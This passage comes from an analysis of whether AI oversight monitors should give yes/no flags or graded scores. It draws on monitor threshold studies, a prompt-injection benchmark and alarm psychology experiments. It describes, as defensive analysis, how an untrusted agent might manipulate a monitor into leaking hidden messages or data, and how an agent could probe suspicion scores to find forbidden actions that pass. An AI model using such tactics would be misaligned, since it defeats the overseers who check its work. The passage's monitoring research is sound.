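Schirmer and colleagues compared the single threshold with two versions of e-valuator, a method that trains a separate classifier for every step and tracks how the evidence builds up. All the monitors used the same safety scores and labelled data. In one test, the monitors checked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B as they solved problems from MATH. Haiku got 90% right and Mistral got 26%. The other tests used conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and FineHarm, a collection with harmfulness labels for individual tokens.

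The single threshold kept false alarms within its limits in these tests, but one version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits for Mistral. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators tended to catch somewhat more wrong answers but caught them much later than the single threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through the answer. The single threshold had the highest true positive rate on FineHarm. On the provoked conversations, a version of e-valuator with a less cautious alarm threshold and a weaker guarantee had the highest rate.

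The quality of the safety score mattered more than the method of turning it into an alarm. With false positives limited to about 30%, monitors using the verifier caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute to obtain, the monitors caught only about 50%.

The results suggest that one well-chosen threshold is enough when the only decision is whether to stop. They don't show that a flag is as informative as a score, because every method in the study ended in a yes/no alarm. The continuous score is also still available inside the system, so an operator can choose a new limit and recalculate λ, or send alarms and their scores to a stronger verifier.

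The guarantees hold only if future outputs resemble the labelled ones. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activity on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain malicious instructions for an agent. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms on at most 10% of cases produced them on 18.7% to 20.0% of the 75 test cases with safe attempts. Gao estimates that chance alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher only about 0.2% of the time.

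A threshold can also stay within its false alarm limit and still be useless. Another of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. That sample was two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, but two more could hardly have made the monitor useful.

Having too few benign cases can prevent an operator from setting a threshold at all. Gao shows that to be 95% confident of a false positive rate below 5%, the operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases (log 0.05/log 0.95, rounded up). On a benchmark of web-browsing agents Gao had only 23, so the monitor raised no alarms, and its false positive rate of zero there doesn't measure how well it works.

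### Other reasons to prefer coarse outputs

Simple rules are quick to apply and treat similar cases alike. Wynants and colleagues generally favour continuous risk estimates, but they accept that risk groups linked to recommended actions help in triage and emergencies, where doctors have little time to deliberate. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* also argues for uniform decisions, but warns that thresholds set at memorable round numbers can be in the wrong place and expose patients to avoidable risk. A monitor threshold of 7 out of 10 is similarly easy to remember and apply, but it may also be in the wrong place.

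A flag also makes it easier to hold people to account. If a company's policy is to review every flagged run within a day, an auditor can count the flagged runs that nobody opened. If staff use their own judgement about scores, the auditor has to decide whether it was reasonable to skip a run that scored 6. This is a good argument for a written threshold, but the company can set one and still report the score.

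False precision is a more serious concern. If a monitor scores a run 73 out of 100 but might give it 65 or 80 on another reading, the score looks more exact than it is. That is a reason to use fewer levels, but few monitors are so inconsistent that only two levels make sense. How reviewers respond to more levels is a separate question.

Security is another reason to limit a monitor's output. A monitor reads material from an untrusted agent, and text in that material could manipulate the monitor into passing on a hidden message or stolen data. A flag can carry at most 1 bit per run and a ten-point score at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Over 10,100 runs, that is about 1.3 kilobytes for flags and 4.2 for scores. A written explanation can carry far more than either, so removing or filtering explanations reduces this risk much more than replacing scores with flags.

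The case for a flag is stronger when the monitor's output goes back to the monitored agent. An agent that saw its suspicion score could try small variations of a forbidden action and keep whichever lowered the score. A plain refusal gives it less information, although it can still learn from repeated attempts. Limits on refusals, such as Claude Code's rule of stopping after three in a row, restrict those attempts. The operator can still see the score even if the agent can't.

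### Acting on the flag and logging the score

Most of these reasons concern the person or program that acts on the output, so an operator can send them a flag and store the score elsewhere at almost no cost. The operator can then use the stored scores where the flag alone fails: to change the threshold, add another monitor's evidence or notice a shift in the agents' behaviour.

The log should also record the monitor's model, prompt and threshold, since a score of 6 under one prompt may not mean the same as a 6 under another. Gao recommends access controls and short retention for monitoring logs, but deleting logs sooner limits how far back an operator can apply a new threshold. A monitor that only answers yes or no produces no written score, but the operator can log the probability of YES where the provider reveals it.

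Logging doesn't help a reviewer who has more flagged runs than time today and needs the scores to choose among them.

It also leaves a gap in the evidence about unflagged runs. If reviewers open only flagged runs, the operator learns how often runs scoring 3, 4 and 5 are harmful, but not how often runs scoring 1 and 2 are. When the loss from a missed harmful run rises from 50 to 200, the operator needs to know whether more than 0.5% of runs scoring 2 are harmful. The operator could find out by reviewing a random sample of those runs, but the sample would have to be large. In the example, 300 reviews would find only about three harmful runs, too few to be confident that the true share is above 0.5%.

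## How people respond to graded and yes/no alarms

A reader who made perfect use of a score would never do worse with it than with a flag, but people might ignore the extra levels, misjudge them or spend too long on them. Psychologists have studied how people respond mostly with alarms in simulated control rooms and cockpits. A yes/no alarm has only green and red, while a likelihood alarm uses three or more levels to show how probable a critical event is, for example green for normal, yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

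Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988. Participants in their experiment did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal". An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. According to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), the graded alarm improved participants' judgements about the signal when the tracking was difficult, but had no effect on the tracking itself.

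### Ignoring alarms, matching them and checking them all

Most of the later experiments describe an alarm by its reliability, the share of its alerts that are correct. The flag in the invented example has a reliability of 13%. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how 256 people responded to yes/no alarms of different reliability.

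Participants running a simulated chemical plant calculated how much of each chemical to order while an alarm inspected containers of the finished product, about six a minute. They had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, and they gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Before the main test, participants practised on 100 containers, and the researchers then told them how often the alarm was right.

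In the first experiment, 56 students had to rely on the alarm because they couldn't inspect the containers. The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and gave false alarms on 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers so that an alarm was correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, a pattern psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Of the 21 participants whose alarms were correct 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly all.

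Ignoring every alarm can be sensible. If 90% of alarms are false and both kinds of mistake cost the same, a person who ignores them all is right 90% of the time. Responding to some of them at random is harder to justify. In probability matching, people respond to about the same share of alarms as are correct. If that share is p, the chance of a right decision is

p² + (1 − p)².

When 30% of alarms are correct, a person who matches that rate by responding to 30% of them at random makes the right choice 58% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. Participants who used a mixed strategy tended to respond more often than matching predicts. They responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were correct, 47% when 30% were, and 66% when half were.

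In the second experiment, 80 students could check a container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals, and it always gave the right answer. This time, no one ignored nearly all the alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When 90% of alarms were correct, they often acted without checking and were right only 87% of the time.

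This checking took time from the other task. Participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less placed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues also noticed that participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a sound container but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through, although the penalties were equal.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, a full check took about 14 seconds. Participants still checked most alarms, and only three ignored more than 80% of them. A fourth experiment added another task, and the extra workload affected how well the option to check kept people from ignoring alarms.

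A reviewer who can open a run is more like the participants who could check the alarms. These results suggest that when most flags are false, such a reviewer may be more likely to give them all equal time than to ignore them. That protects against missed harm as long as the reviewer has time to read every flagged run.

### Splitting one alert into two

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a yes/no alarm with a three-stage alarm while participants did a second task. Both systems gave an alert at the same threshold, and 43% of alerts were correct. The three-stage system divided its alerts into red alarms, 88% of which were correct, and yellow warnings, 29% of which were correct.

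Participants with the yes/no alarm responded to about 70% of alerts. Those with the three-stage alarm responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings, which came to 47% of all alerts. They ignored more alerts in total, but mostly the ones that were probably false.

The response rates give approximate outcomes if we assume that people couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. Out of every 100 alerts, 43 are correct. With the yes/no alarm, people respond to about 30 of these and to 40 false alerts. With three stages, they respond to half as many false alerts (20), but also to slightly fewer correct ones (27 or 28).

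Wiczorek and Manzey also found that trust and performance on both tasks were higher with the three-stage alarm. The option to check alerts improved decisions with both systems. It reduced performance on the other task with the yes/no alarm, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, but not with the three-stage alarm. This difference suggests that participants used the colours to decide where to spend their time.

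### Two, three, four or five stages

If three alarm stages are better than two, four might be better still. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) assigned 44 students to alarms with two, three or four stages. The students ordered chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers, and couldn't check whether the alerts were correct. Each wrong decision lost them two points, worth four euro cents. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system gave 68 alerts.

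| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share correct | Average responses |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with two, and all of these differences between systems were statistically significant. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The systems didn't differ significantly in the number of faulty containers missed or in performance on the ordering task.

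We can use the average responses to estimate the errors behind this result and to compare these responses with those of an ideal reader. Because the two kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal reader would respond only to alerts that are more likely to be correct than false.

| System | Unnecessary repairs | Alerts wrongly ignored | Total errors | Ideal reader's errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
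| Two stages | 22 | 13 | 35 | 29 |
| Three stages | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Four stages | 9 | 9 | 18 | 17 |

The fourth stage helped the participants, though it wouldn't help an ideal reader. With three stages, participants responded to 12 yellow alerts that were more likely to be false than true, which added about five errors. With four, the yellow alerts were so unreliable that participants ignored them. An ideal reader would ignore yellow alerts in both systems, and would make the same number of errors whether they responded to amber alerts or ignored them, because amber alerts are correct exactly half the time.

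The experiment can't show whether people used all four alert levels. They responded to most red and amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated yellow like green. In that case, a yes/no alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber should work just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?*, with 60 students and a similar task. They compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two yes/no alarms, one liberal and one conservative. The liberal alarm alerted at the lowest of the four-stage system's thresholds, so 43% of its alerts were correct. The conservative alarm used the middle threshold, and 69% of its alerts were correct. The main measure was joint sensitivity, or how well the person and the alarm together distinguished faulty containers from sound ones.

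The four-stage alarm and the conservative yes/no alarm produced higher joint sensitivity than the liberal yes/no alarm. The three-stage alarm didn't, although it had reduced errors in the previous experiment. Participants with the conservative yes/no alarm also missed the fewest faulty containers, even though that alarm itself missed more of them than the other alarms did.

The figures from the 2014 experiment help explain this. An alarm with the conservative threshold would miss about seven of the 30 faulty containers, while the liberal alarm would miss only one. But participants ignored 30 of the liberal alarm's 68 alerts, including about 13 that were correct. A threshold that catches more faults doesn't help if people ignore too many of the alerts.

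The result also fits the argument that two actions need only two labels. When the penalties are equal, responding is worthwhile if a fault is more likely than not, and the conservative threshold is close to that point. An ideal reader who responded to every alert at that threshold would make about 17 errors, as they would with three or four stages.

A monitor's operator can't copy the conservative threshold directly, because missing a harmful run is usually far worse than doing an unnecessary review. In the invented example, when the break-even probability is 2%, even the best threshold produces mostly false alarms.

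Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, looked for the point where adding stages to an alarm stops helping. Forty-eight participants used alarms with three, four or five stages while doing other tasks. They made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but there was no significant difference between four and five. Balaud and Manzey concluded that four was the best number. With so few participants, the experiment may not have been able to detect a small benefit from a fifth stage.

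The number of stages may also matter less than where their boundaries lie. The four-stage alarm in the 2014 experiment had its middle boundary near the probability at which responding became worthwhile. A four-stage alarm without a boundary there might have done no better than a three-stage one.

### When grading doesn't help

Graded alerts should become more valuable as checking gets slower, because skipping an unpromising alert then saves more time. For example, a person who stopped checking the three-stage alarm's 52 yellow warnings would save about seven minutes if each check took eight seconds, and about 12 minutes if each took 14.

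*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two studies of graded alarms. Participants handled several tasks and could check alerts against other information. The studies varied the mix of alert types and how burdensome checking was. The mix did not affect performance, and the graded alarm still showed no benefit over the yes/no alarm when checking was more burdensome.

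This result deserves as much weight as the positive ones. It comes from the same research group that had previously found that three-stage alarms helped people who could check alerts. It is also closer to AI monitoring than the experiments in which participants had to accept or reject an alert without looking further, because someone reviewing an AI monitor's alert can check it by reading the run, which takes effort.

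One possible explanation is that participants checked alerts whatever their colour. Manzey and colleagues' participants kept checking alarms that were 90% likely to be false, and someone who does that with yellow warnings gains nothing from knowing they are yellow. Alternatively, the burden of checking may have led people to ignore more alerts with both systems. In either case, an operator can't assume that showing reviewers a score will save them time, because the saving depends on whether they leave low-scoring runs unread.

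Wickens and Colcombe also found no general benefit from grading alerts, and they found some costs. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small display of air traffic. An alert warned them if another aircraft was likely to come within three miles, and a three-level version could also give an intermediate warning. Each pilot used both versions.

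In the first experiment, the yes/no alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Pilots detected conflicts equally well with the yes/no and three-level alerts, but their average tracking error was about 7% larger with the three-level alert (282 against 265). In the second experiment, the yes/no alert made four false alarms for every miss. When tracking was difficult, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with the three-level alert than with the yes/no alert.

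One possible reason, based on the alert counts, is that the three-level system gave the pilots an uncertain middle category without giving them a top alert they could trust more. In the first experiment, 81% of its top alerts were correct, compared with 78% of the yes/no alerts. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. In the control-room experiments, by contrast, the red alarm was correct 88% of the time, about twice as often as the yes/no alarm. The pilots could also see the other aircraft and judge the distances themselves, so they depended less on the alert.

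The cockpit results are therefore weak evidence against graded alarms in general, but better evidence that an extra level can be a burden when it doesn't separate good alerts from bad ones. Reviewers would have the same problem with a monitor if the actions it scored 8 were no more likely to be harmful than those it scored 7.

These results also complicate the case for a conservative threshold. Pilots whose alarm made more false alarms than misses detected conflicts more accurately than pilots whose alarm made equal numbers of both, and their average tracking error was about 11% smaller. These were different groups of pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the gain in accuracy. Even so, the result suggests that people can tolerate some false alarms when most alerts are correct. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending it to much lower thresholds, where most alerts would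 be false.

### From warning lights to long AI runs

Most participants in these experiments were students who had a few seconds to respond to each alert, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's work may need many minutes to read one run. At ten minutes each, the 575 flagged runs in the invented example would take about 96 hours to read. Manzey and colleagues' participants could check nearly every alarm because a check took only 8 to 14 seconds, so their behaviour doesn't show what a reviewer who can't check everything would do.

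In the control-room experiments, checking a container also showed participants for certain whether it had a problem. A reviewer can read a whole run and still be wrong about it, for instance by overlooking one command or accepting a plausible excuse for it. A high score might make the reviewer look harder, and a low one might encourage skimming. The experiments didn't test this, because the alarm had no further influence on participants' decisions once they had checked a container.

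Faults were also much more common than misconduct is likely to be. In the experiments that compared two, three and four stages, 30% of containers were faulty, while just under 1% of runs in the invented example are harmful. The least reliable graded alert, the yellow warning in the four-stage system, was correct 18% of the time, and participants almost never responded to it. A run that scores 3 in the example is 4.8% likely to be harmful but can still be worth reviewing. If reviewers ignored 3s as often as those participants ignored yellow warnings, they would miss nearly all of the 20 harmful runs with that score. A yes/no flag with a rule to read every flagged run would avoid this.

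The participants had some advantages over people who review an AI monitor's scores. They practised with feedback and then learned how often each kind of alert was correct, whereas a reviewer who sees a 7 out of 10 may not know how often items with that score turn out to be harmful. The alarms also used no more than five stages, and most had verbal labels such as "probably too high". A ten-point scale gives reviewers more levels to learn, usually with less explanation.

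Permission requests from coding agents are closer to the laboratory tasks, because a busy user has to decide quickly on each request and most requests are harmless. Anthropic saw Claude Code users approve requests almost automatically, which resembles the cry-wolf effect. But approving a harmless request is correct, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

Reviewers can get many of the benefits of a score without seeing it. Software can use the scores to sort runs, combine monitors or apply a new threshold, then give reviewers an ordered list without the scores. The experiments on human responses are therefore more relevant to whether reviewers should see the score than to whether the monitor should produce one.

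A developer could test whether seeing suspicion scores helps reviewers, apart from the benefit of having the runs sorted by score. Two groups would review the same runs in the same sorted order, including some with known misconduct, but only one group would see the scores. Any difference between the groups in the harm they found or the time they took would then come from seeing the scores.
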